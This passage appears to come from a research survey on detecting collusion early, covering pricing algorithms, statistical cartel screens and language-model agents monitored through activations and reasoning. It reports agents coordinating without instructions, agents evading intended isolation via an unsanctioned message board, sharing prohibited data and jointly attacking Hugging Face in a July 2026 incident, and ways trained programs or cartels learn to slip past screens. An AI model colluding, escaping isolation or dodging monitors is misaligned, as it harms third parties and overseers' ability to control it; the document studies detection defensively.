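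Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 Boston rentals as separate firms, using the actual rents as the competitive benchmark. In all four settings where they varied the time horizon, at least 90% of rents were above the benchmark five periods after the experiments ended. Most of the increase came within 50 periods.

Baek and colleagues' two-firm simulations are a better test of an alarm. When both firms experimented around 0.66, just below the competitive price, about a quarter of 2,500 runs stayed near that price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. All the runs had the same settings, so those that stayed low are good controls. Baek and colleagues compare only the final prices, but correlations in the first few periods might show whether a run was heading toward the monopoly price.

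### When exploration ends

In models by Banchio and Mantegazza and by Baek and colleagues, firms that explore too little do not learn what a different price would earn. Chica and colleagues study the extreme case, in which Q-learning firms experiment until a fixed deadline and then always charge the price they rate highest.

A high price provably locks in permanently if the firms' value tables meet two conditions at the deadline. First, every firm must rate the high price above all others, both after the last pair of prices and after a period in which everyone charged the high price. Second, no firm may expect more from undercutting than it would earn by charging the high price forever. These conditions concern only what the programs have learned, so undercutting may actually be more profitable. If it is, the programs never correct their mistake, because no firm tries undercutting after the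 deadline.

Lock-in can happen even if all the estimates start at zero. If every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase, none learns anything about undercutting. The proven lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most 1 in 50,625 for two firms with 15 prices. This bound covers only that one path, so it isn't an estimate of how often lock-in occurs. The competitive price can lock in the same way.

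A forced price cut would miss some of these cases. A program that rates the high price best in every situation won't retaliate, so the test would show no punishment even though prices stay high. An engineer could instead let copies of the programs experiment again after the deadline. If the high price lasts only because no program has tried undercutting it, the price should fall once one does.

Chica and colleagues also identify a capture time, the point at which lock-in becomes certain even though the firms are still experimenting, because the high price leads every alternative by more than the remaining updates could reverse. An alarm at that moment is the only signal for pricing programs that can't be false, but it comes late. Their constants imply that, for tables that start at zero, the learning rates of all remaining experimental periods must add up to less than ¼. With a constant learning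 rate of 0.05, the alarm can sound at most four periods before the deadline. The firms will often be charging the high price by then, so the alarm mainly predicts that the price will last.

The exploration schedule is available much earlier. Frick argues that a program can't learn to collude against a rival that prices randomly, which implies that the danger begins only once exploration has fallen. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a compatible result for firms that leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates. Prices converge to the competitive level if the firms keep experimenting enough, but many final prices are possible if the experiments fade too quickly.

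Wu and Zeevi illustrate this with three runs under the same fading schedule. One ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price, and one in between. An observer can therefore use the schedule to decide which systems to watch and when, but not to predict how a particular run will turn out.

Policy entropy may not reveal the change either. Frick's algorithm adjusts its exploration to keep the average randomness of its prices near a fixed target, so average entropy would stay roughly constant whether the programs learned to collude or to compete. An observer would have to look for entropy falling in some situations while rising in others.

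### Auditing for regret

A regulator without access to the learning process could test whether a seller's prices make sense for a firm acting on its own. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose such an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. It measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned per period by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one:

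max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ].

Here pₜ is the price in period t, uₜ is the profit a given price would have earned in that period with the rival's prices unchanged, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. If both firms in the example market charge 1, each earns 0.50. If one had charged 0.75 instead, it would have earned 0.5625, so its regret is 0.0625. Regret is zero at the competitive price.

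The replacements depend on the seller's own price to allow for its use of private information. Hotels, for instance, may all charge more on busy days without colluding. Comparing the seller's earnings with those from one fixed price would be too lenient. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller who charges 0.30 to customers unwilling to pay much and colludes at 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned more, but replacing only the 0.66 price with 0.60 would have.

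For each period, the audit needs the probability the program gave to every price, the price it charged and the resulting sales. It also needs a range for the seller's costs, but not the exact costs, the code or the rivals' prices. To estimate what other prices would have earned, it gives more weight to sales at rarely used prices, so the program must charge every price with some minimum probability. With 15 prices and a minimum of 1% each, a program that otherwise never explores would have to choose at random in 15% of periods. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) remove the minimum-probability requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* by testing the highest regret compatible with the data.

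The original test can also need a lot of data. Suppose there are only two prices, the higher one is 1, and the seller charges each at least 10% of the time. To measure regret to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about two million periods. Fewer may often be enough, because the formula gives a worst-case guarantee, but two million periods is twice as long as Calvano and colleagues' programs took to settle.

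A seller that passes the test has priced almost as well as it could for some plausible level of costs. Passing doesn't prove that the seller competed, because it could act as though its costs were higher than they are. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a simulation in which Q-learners' high prices passed for this reason. Failing doesn't prove collusion either, since a program may price badly or explore too little for the test.

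Unlike learning signals, the audit has a known error rate, and drift in both sellers' prices does not create regret by itself. But it is a poor early warning, because a high price causes regret only after the seller has charged it, and averaging over the whole record dilutes a recent change. If the firms in the example compete for 900,000 periods and then charge the monopoly price for 100,000, their average regret is only about 0.006. Starting the average later would reduce this dilution but leave less data. Programs that are still learning to compete also have regret.

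An examiner who can query the frozen policies can also graph them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, draw an arrow from each combination of prices to the one the programs would choose next. In graphs of policies learned by Q-learners, Δ correlated strongly with the number of arrows leading directly into the prices where the programs settle, and with the extent to which routes through the graph pass through a single combination. Graphing copies of the policies saved during training would show whether this structure appears before prices rise. Unlike regret, the graphs could also show how the programs would respond to prices they have not yet charged.

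### Are the effects artefacts?

Many researchers doubt that simulated collusion is good evidence about real markets. In a 2022 critique quoted by Hartline and colleagues, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined Calvano and colleagues' algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn to collude. Baek and colleagues add that the programs' memory, discount factor and exploration rate all need careful tuning for collusion to last.

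Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) note in *Beyond Human Intervention* that experimenters usually give both programs the same settings, which is also artificial. When the settings differed, the programs rarely reached an outcome in which every firm earned supracompetitive profits. Real rivals would have little reason to choose identical settings unless they agreed on them or bought the same software. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when firms don't all change prices at once, collusion depends strongly on what information the programs use.

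Firms might also avoid the methods that produce high prices. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand estimates earns more than one that ignores them, and if all sellers include them, prices become competitive. This weakens the case that ignoring rivals reliably leads to collusion. Baek and colleagues also cite a proof by Bichler and colleagues that several common learning algorithms converge to the competitive price.

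The counterargument is that high prices don't depend on one finely tuned set-up. Grondin and colleagues gave their programs a second objective and had them model the other agents. These changes restored high prices even when settings differed. Frick's programs reached high prices much faster with a more modern algorithm, and the firms in Baek and colleagues' study reached them using only a regression. Customers also pay the higher price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious.

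That reply shows convincingly that the risk is real, but not how often real firms would face it. The variety of algorithms also makes early detection harder. In Baek and colleagues' market, correlated price histories raise prices by distorting a demand regression, which coupled Q-learners don't have. An alarm that works for one algorithm may have nothing to measure in another, so an examiner would need to calibrate it on the software the firms actually use, with different settings for each firm.

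## Statistical screens for human cartels

Competition authorities can rarely inspect how firms decide on their prices, so economists have long looked for collusion in the prices themselves. A screen is a statistical test that flags markets or bids worth investigating. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) distinguishes screening from verification, the much slower work of ruling out competitive explanations.

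High prices alone are a poor screen for cartels. Margins can also be high because of patents or customers who don't shop around, and cartels are so rare that most alarms would be false. Harrington expects fewer false alarms from abrupt price changes, because the changes in cost or demand that could explain them without collusion are usually visible.

Investigating suspicious patterns can also fail to uncover collusion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate identical bids for government contracts. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit did not uncover a single conspiracy in six years.

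### Why a cartel may steady prices

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues looked for unusually steady prices, which a cartel may prefer for several reasons. Every price change forces its members to negotiate again. Members also know their own costs better than their partners do, and a fixed price removes the temptation to misreport them. A cartel that passes on only part of each cost change may also be harder for customers to detect. In all three cases, prices respond less to costs than they would under competition.

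Their evidence comes from a group of suppliers that rigged bids for frozen perch sold to a US military purchasing centre. The conspiracy collapsed after reports of an investigation. The average price then fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, while the standard deviation of weekly prices rose by 263%, from about 8 cents to 28. The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52%.

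Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to more than 260 petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002, looking for clusters of neighbouring stations with high, steady prices. They found none. Price variation, measured relative to each station's average price, was only about 1.5 times as large at the most variable station as at the least variable one. For perch, it had changed more than fourfold. The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed collusion. The researchers doubt whether screening is a good use of a competition authority's limited resources.

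The perch data show how a cartel ends, but the start of one could look quite different. Suppose the same change happened in reverse, with the price jumping from $2.97 to $3.54 in one week, and an observer tracked the standard deviation over the last 40 weeks. The jump adds variation, so the standard deviation would first rise from 28 cents to about 36. It would take 31 weeks to get back to 28 cents and 39 weeks to fall to half that level. The observer would do better to watch the price level, because customers would be paying 19% more from the first week.

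Not every cartel steadies its prices. *A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion* (Crede, 2015) cites a study of 11 cartels that found price variance to be a robust sign of collusion, but it also cites a study of the citric acid and lysine cartels that had mixed results.

### Testing for a break

A more general approach is to model how prices normally respond to market conditions and test whether this relationship changes. A simple price equation is

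change in price = a × change in costs + b × change in demand + c × change in market structure + error.

Under stable competition, the coefficients a, b and c should stay roughly constant. A cartel might pass on less of each cost increase, which lowers a, or raise prices for no visible reason, which produces large errors.

Investigators who already suspect a date can use the Chow test, which checks whether separate coefficients before and after that date fit the data significantly better than one set. Harrington warns that the date must come from other evidence, such as the founding of a trade association. Someone who picks the most dramatic moment in the price series will find a "significant" break too easily. When the date is unknown, investigators can test every possible date and take the largest test statistic, but they need a higher threshold to account for the search.

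Crede tried this approach on monthly pasta prices in three countries from 2003 to 2012. The price equations included wheat, energy, labour and borrowing costs, as well as household spending. For each country, Crede ran nine tests, which differed in method and in how much data they used at a time.

| Market | Cartel | Tests that found a break (5% level) | First estimated break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | October 2006 to March 2008 | 7 of 9 | June 2007 |
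| Spain | July to September 2007 | 8 of 9 | March, April or July 2007 |
| France | None | 2 of 9 | None |

Crede accepts a break only if most of the tests agree, and this rule classifies all three countries correctly. France is a useful control because it had no cartel, yet its pasta prices rose by about 30% when wheat became expensive. Without the cost variables, several tests would have wrongly found a break there. But a single market without a cartel is little evidence of the false-alarm rate, and a rule that needed only one positive test would have flagged France.

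The Italian break comes eight months after the cartel began, when the cartel first visibly affected prices. Crede points out that this is nine months before the Italian authority detected the cartel. However, the break did not precede the price rise, and Crede found it using data up to 2012. The dating method also required at least about eight months between breaks, so an analyst using the same minimum at the time could hardly have dated the break before early 2008, shortly before the authority acted.

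The March and April dates for Spain are imprecise estimates rather than early warnings, because the Spanish cartel lasted only three months, which is too short for the method to separate its beginning from its end.

### Legal and estimated dates

*Cartel Dating* (Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel, 2016) studies a European cartel in sodium chlorate, a chemical used to bleach paper pulp. According to the European Commission, the cartel began in September 1994, when two producers met in Helsinki and agreed on price rises for 1995. It formally ended in February 2000, when one producer renounced it at a trade association meeting.

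Boswijk and colleagues looked for shifts in the price level in monthly data from 1993 to 2005. They estimated that the cartel began to affect prices in January 1995 and began to lose its effect only in February 2002, two years after its legal end. Prices took another year to return fully to the estimated competitive level. Using the legal dates instead reduces the estimated damages by about 28%, because those dates leave out two years of overcharging and count those years as competitive, which inflates the estimated competitive price.

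A search for a single break in prices found none, because prices rose and later fell back. The test statistic was 1.4. The threshold for detecting a break was about 4 for a date fixed in advance, about 9 for an unknown date, and about 15 once Boswijk and colleagues used simulations to account for each month's price depending on earlier ones.

When they allowed two breaks, the statistic rose to 27, well above its threshold. Their claim that all their tests agree on two breaks is true only if a period between breaks can be as short as 10% of the sample. With a minimum of 15%, no result reaches the simulated thresholds they recommend. Two of the three also worked as expert witnesses for a company that supplied the data and was suing the cartel's members. The two-year gap is plausible, since buyers often had multi-year contracts, but the exact dates are less certain than they look.

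### Monitoring prices as they arrive

Dating a break afterwards is easier than detecting it live, because a live monitor has to decide every month whether to raise an alarm without seeing later data.

One solution is to fit the price equation to a period of competition, keep it fixed, and add up the errors as new prices arrive. The cumulative-sum rule does this with

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the amount by which the price exceeds its prediction in month t, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops small errors from accumulating, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and a cartel forms in month 4.

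| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, z | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Sum, S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

No single error reaches two standard deviations, but the sum passes 4 in month 8. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this rule takes about eight months on average to detect a lasting price rise of one standard deviation, and gives a false alarm about once in 28 years. Testing each month separately would take about 25 months to detect the same rise at the same false-alarm rate.

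Raising h to 5 lengthens the average delay to about ten months and the time between false alarms to 78 years. With 28 years between false alarms in each market, an authority watching 100 markets would still get three or four a year. Real pricing errors also tend to persist from month to month, which makes false alarms more frequent. To look for steadier prices rather than higher ones, a monitor could replace z with 1 − z², which averages zero as long as the variance stays the same.

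### Screens trained on known cartels

Public auctions provide richer data because authorities can also see the losing bids. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, took groups of three firms that had bid against each other at least three times and calculated 36 statistics on the distribution of their bids. They trained machine-learning algorithms on three quarters of the groups and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results of the best algorithm in each country and the average relative variation of the bids (standard deviation divided by mean).

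| Country | Collusive groups detected | False alarms among competitive groups | Variation, collusive groups | Variation, competitive groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 96.9% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Switzerland | 90.0% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Italy | 89.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 30.7% |

Bids varied less in collusive groups than in competitive ones in all three countries. But no single threshold would work everywhere, because bids from collusive groups in Italy varied three times as much as bids from competitive groups in Japan.

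The detection rates come from samples in which half the groups were collusive, but the full Italian data contain 1,474 collusive groups and 21,340 competitive ones. At the rates in the table, the algorithm would flag about 1,325 collusive groups and 2,070 competitive ones, so only 39% of the flagged groups would be collusive.

The tests were also easier than a search for an unknown cartel. Two groups can share two firms and many of the same auctions, so some of the test data closely resembled the training data. In Japan, the collusive groups came from before an official investigation and the competitive ones from after it. The competition law and the bidding rules had changed by then, so the algorithm may partly have learned to tell the two periods apart.

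Proz and Huber (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, had a similar problem. They classified up to 98% of electricity auctions correctly when they pooled two Italian cases and included suppliers outside the cartels. Accuracy was 79% on a smaller dataset of 37 auctions from one case, with only the colluding suppliers. They warn that the algorithms may have fitted peculiarities of these two cases. Neither study held out a whole cartel for testing, which would have shown better how well the algorithms work on a new one.

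### A cartel that imitated competition

Some cartels produce the patterns that investigators expect from competitors. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) studied road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, who rigged almost every contract from 1999 to March 2005. A written agreement required weekly meetings and gave priority to firms that were close to the site and had little other work. These firms probably had the lowest costs. The others submitted higher bids, which they had to be able to justify. Firms that broke the rules risked losing their supply of asphalt. According to Imhof and colleagues, the cartel raised prices by at least 45%.

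Imhof and colleagues applied two tests that Bajari and Ye proposed in 2003. Both begin by estimating how each firm's bids depend on costs, such as distance and workload. The first test checks whether the parts of firms' bids that costs don't explain are unrelated, as they should be if the firms compete. The second checks whether the firms' bids respond to costs in the same way, as they also should under competition. The first test missed 83% of the 103 pairs of colluding firms, and the second missed 67%.

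Only four pairs failed both tests, so 56 pairs, or 54%, passed both. Imhof and colleagues report 42%, apparently because they swapped two labels. The second test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel had ended (54%) than during it (33%), but the later sample was small.

Harrington had pointed out this weakness in 2004. If all cartel members raise their competitive bids by the same percentage, the bids keep their normal relationship to costs. Imhof and colleagues think simpler screens, based on how bids are distributed, would probably have caught the cartel, and recommend combining methods.

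### Cartels that react to screens

A cartel that knows about a screen can try to evade it. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a badly chosen screen can even help firms collude.

In their example, firms bid repeatedly for contracts, and the lowest bid wins. The firms care too little about future profits to sustain collusion, so each would gain by undercutting the others. Suppose an authority announces that it will investigate all the firms if the winning bid ever changes abruptly. The firms can then all bid the highest permitted price from the start. If one of them undercuts, the winning bid falls and the authority penalises everyone, including the firm that undercut. If the penalty is large enough, no firm undercuts, so the test for a structural break makes collusion sustainable.

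To prevent this, Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe" tests, which a competitive firm will almost certainly pass given enough data, whatever the other firms do. A firm can then always escape punishment by competing, so the cartel can't use the test as a threat. They prove that safe tests do not noticeably widen the possibilities for collusion and in some cases make it impossible. But any cartel that survives in their model learns to pass the tests, so passing does not show that firms are competing.

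They also find signs of adaptation in about 400 public auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura. Screens often flag bids that are suspiciously close together, and in Tsuchiura hardly any losing bids were very close to the winning one. The gap is itself suspicious, because winners gave up profit if they could have charged slightly more without losing the contract. But it is only suggestive evidence that firms were avoiding a screen, since a mediator coordinating the bids could leave the same gap.

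Learning agents might adapt too, even if they are given no information about the screen. If an engineer penalises pricing programs whenever a screen flags them, training will favour programs that avoid being flagged, either by competing or by coordinating in a way the screen doesn't detect. The engineer should therefore keep at least one test, such as swapping partners, out of the training process.

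### From markets to training runs

These screens all use market outcomes, so they can usually detect an effect only after it has begun. In a few cases, there may have been earlier signs. Harrington notes that prices were abnormally low before the cartels in graphite electrodes and citric acid. Oklahoma's highway department began receiving identical bids for asphalt only some time after the refiners had formed an association. But low prices and trade associations are also common in markets where no cartel forms, and these examples come from cartels that investigators already knew about.

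The dated cartels show that coordination can begin well before prices change. About three months passed between the Helsinki meeting and the first estimated effect on sodium chlorate prices, and eight months between the start of the Italian pasta cartel and the break in prices. During that time, the evidence of coordination was in the firms' meetings and documents. The value estimates and policies of pricing programs might contain a similar warning. We can't learn from human cartels whether they do, because the firms agreed on a plan before carrying it out, whereas programs may learn to coordinate only by charging high prices and observing the results.

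The statistical methods carry over more easily. An engineer could apply the cumulative-sum rule to both the price and a learning signal and see which alarm comes first. Control runs would provide both thresholds without any assumption about the distribution of errors. The engineer could also adapt the price equation to predict how a signal normally changes as exploration and the learning rate fall, then monitor how far the actual signal departs from the prediction.

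Control runs are also a safer benchmark than a run's own past. During the Ticino cartel, the lowest bids were close to or above the official engineers' cost estimates, because the engineers had come to treat the cartel's prices as normal. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were roughly 30 percentage points below the estimates. An alarm that keeps updating its baseline from recent training could similarly miss coordination that develops slowly, because the baseline would come to include it.

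## Language-model agents that coordinate without retraining

Agents built on language models can agree on a plan within a single task, much as members of a human cartel can in one meeting. Their weights stay fixed while they work, so there is no training curve or value table to inspect. But each action also depends on the agent's context, meaning all the text it has received and written so far, which grows with every round.

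As coordination develops, an observer can follow what the agents do in each round, what they write (to each other or as reasoning before they act), and their activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An engineer can still estimate policy entropy by running an agent a hundred times from the same saved context and counting its choices. The engineer can also delete another agent's messages from the context and check whether the choices change.

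*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) shows that conventions can form during a conversation without retraining. Four families of language models played standard games and exchanged numbers as signals. All four used a small set of numbers related to the payoffs, and repetition strengthened these conventions. The effect on cooperation differed from model to model. Because the agents were instructed to send signals, the experiment can't show when they would start on their own.

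### Synergy in a guessing game

Riedl studied coordination without messages. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents get stuck in this game. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all then guess 14, it is 140. The group needs a mix such as seven guesses of 14 and three of 13, so the agents have to behave differently from one another without discussing it.

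Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the control, agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

The main measure was synergy, the information that agents carry jointly but not singly. For each pair of agents, Riedl split what their current guesses reveal about their next guesses into four parts:

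total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergy.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone. A separate measure of alignment was how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error.

| | Control | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

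The control groups therefore had strong synergy over time but little alignment. The agents' guesses were linked from round to round but carried almost no information about the group's next error. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so anyone looking only at outcomes would have missed the difference.

The game itself produces some synergy, because every agent reacts to feedback on whether the total of all their guesses is too high. Two agents' guesses can therefore help predict their next guesses even if neither agent thinks about the other. Riedl tested for this by shuffling the data and, in a stricter check, by subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that kept halving the range.

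The results depended heavily on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, only the third condition passed the stricter check. When Riedl removed a simple time trend instead, only the first two passed. An alarm based on synergy could therefore flag opposite groups depending on what the engineer treats as normal.

### Did early synergy predict success?

Most of Riedl's results cover the whole game, so they can't show whether synergy came before success. Whole-game synergy is also a misleading predictor of success, because groups that fail keep playing and have more time to develop synergy.

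To analyze performance, Riedl therefore measured synergy in only the first ten rounds. Neither early synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014), with each strengthening the other's association with success. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also contribute different things towards it.

This is a weak basis for an alarm. About 23% of the groups had finished before round ten, so Riedl reweighted the others to compensate. Ten rounds also provide only nine round-to-round steps to fill the 16-cell table for each pair of agents. Riedl doesn't report testing the relationship on new groups.

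A second measure of synergy, calculated for the group as a whole, was highly significant when all 600 groups were pooled. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, fewer than expected by chance. Pooling hundreds of groups can establish that synergy exists, but an alarm would need to detect it in a single group.

The results also depend on the model. In the control condition, groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved the game 11% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for three more capable models. One of these, Qwen3, often got stuck in endless loops of reasoning about what the other agents might be doing. Its written reasoning often mentioned that the group was oscillating, so an observer could have noticed this by reading it, without calculating synergy.

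### Detecting collusion from activations

Agents don't always put their coordination into words, so Rose and colleagues looked for it in the models' activations. They developed a detection framework called HELIOS and a set of test scenarios called NARCBENCH.

In the training scenarios, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios twice, once with honest agents and once with some agents instructed to steer the vote towards the worse option. These colluders could first plan in a private channel. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents. The probe gives every agent a suspicion score.

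Several rules can turn these scores into a verdict on the group. Suppose four agents' scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1. One rule takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.8. If all four agents colluded and scored 2, the first rule would still flag the group, but the second would give zero. Rose and colleagues found that no rule was best for every model and task.

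| Test | Separation of collusive and honest cases (AUC) | Collusion detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same voting task, new subject areas | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Six other kinds of task | Well above chance | 38% with the best rule |
| Card game with hidden signals | 0.99 to 1.00 with the best rule | 100% with the best rule |
| Collusion without instructions | 0.49 to 0.73 | Not reported |

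The detection rates in the last column come from one model, Llama 3.1 70B. A rate of 38% would be modest in practice. If 20 of 1,000 groups colluded, the detector would catch about 8 of them and falsely flag about 10 others.

The last row matters most for detecting unplanned coordination. In that test, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough information to check it properly, and they sometimes accepted it anyway. Three of the five rules did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUC of 0.73.

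The probe may have transferred only partially because it learned to recognise agents that had been instructed to collude. Agents that drift into collusion have no such instruction in their context. The labels may also have contributed. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent colluded, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

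*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports better results for detecting collusion in simulated auctions. Its monitor looks for unusual activations and tests how much changing one agent's hidden message would change another's bid. The AUC was 0.993 when the bidders all used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Rival firms might well use different models, so the lower figure may be closer to how well the monitor would do in a real market.

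### From classifying collusion to dating it

HELIOS classifies collusion that is already present and does not forecast its onset. In the instructed runs, the first prompt assigns the colluders their role, so there is no earlier honest period in which a warning could appear.

Rose and colleagues describe how to monitor a group round by round but leave large-scale testing to future work. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor each round. The factor tends to be above 1 when the activations look collusive, but its expected value must be at most 1 when the agents are honest, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability that an honest group's score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the monitor checks.

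If collusion starts in the first round and multiplies the score by 1.5 each round, the alarm goes off after eight rounds. Suppose instead that the agents are honest for the first ten rounds, and each honest round multiplies the score by 0.8. The score falls to 0.11, and the alarm then goes off only after 13 rounds of collusion. A monitor meant to identify when collusion began should therefore keep the score from falling too far, as the cumulative-sum rule does for prices.

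Honest rounds are also hard to guarantee in a new setting. To calibrate the factors, an engineer would have to run honest groups on the same task, and the emergent-collusion results suggest that calibration on a different task might not carry over.

### Coordination without instructions

Recent experiments show that language-model agents can start coordinating without being asked. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a store that the prompt described as being for their own convenience. They read a partner's intermediate result from it, even though nobody had told them that other agents existed.

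Models differed greatly in whether they left such a result for a partner to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did so in every trial, Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The same level of shared activity could therefore be normal for one model and a clear warning for another. The study doesn't show that the agents intended to coordinate, and an agent that saves notes for itself can help a partner by accident.

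*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) suggests examining the agents' situation before the agents themselves. Its agents considered whether their own observations were sufficient and whether others had relevant information. An engineer can often tell in advance when a task is too hard for one agent to solve alone and a shared channel is available. Like a pricing program's exploration schedule, these conditions indicate which runs to watch, but not when coordination will begin.

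Reading activity logs takes as much care as reading training curves. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed thousands of agents that wrote to a small public wiki over about six weeks in mid-2026. A first analysis grouped edits to the same page into time windows, compared them with randomised data, and gave a p-value of about 0.0005 for coordination between agents. The paper then uses the same data to demonstrate four pitfalls in this kind of analysis, so even a result that matches expectations needs checking.

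### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The following timeline combines a technical report by OpenAI with *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

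| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message on an earlier board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI observes board activity |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert find agents using a board, but let the evaluation continue |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the affected system, which erases the old board |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board at about 16:00 and the main board at about 23:00 |
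| 11 July | The joint attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Joint activity on the new board began about two and a half days before the attack and grew quickly. According to METR, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. No statistical test of dependence was necessary, because isolated agents should not have been exchanging any messages.

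The lead time is 60 days if coordination began with the first post in May, and two and a half days if it began with the new board. The alert that stopped the evaluation came eight days after the attack started.

Before July, staff had twice noticed message boards, an early trace of the coordination, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this communication. A more sensitive detector would not have helped if people had responded to its alarm in the same way.

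OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed the board, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate. That rate could be high, because researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

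In OpenAI's tests, tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. This fits the idea that agents turn to one another when they can't succeed alone.

The agents' weights were fixed during the evaluation, but OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning from one of the earlier training runs behind the main model involved. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. An alarm that tracked the serious cases might have detected this change before the evaluation began, but one that counted every unauthorised message equally would have missed it.
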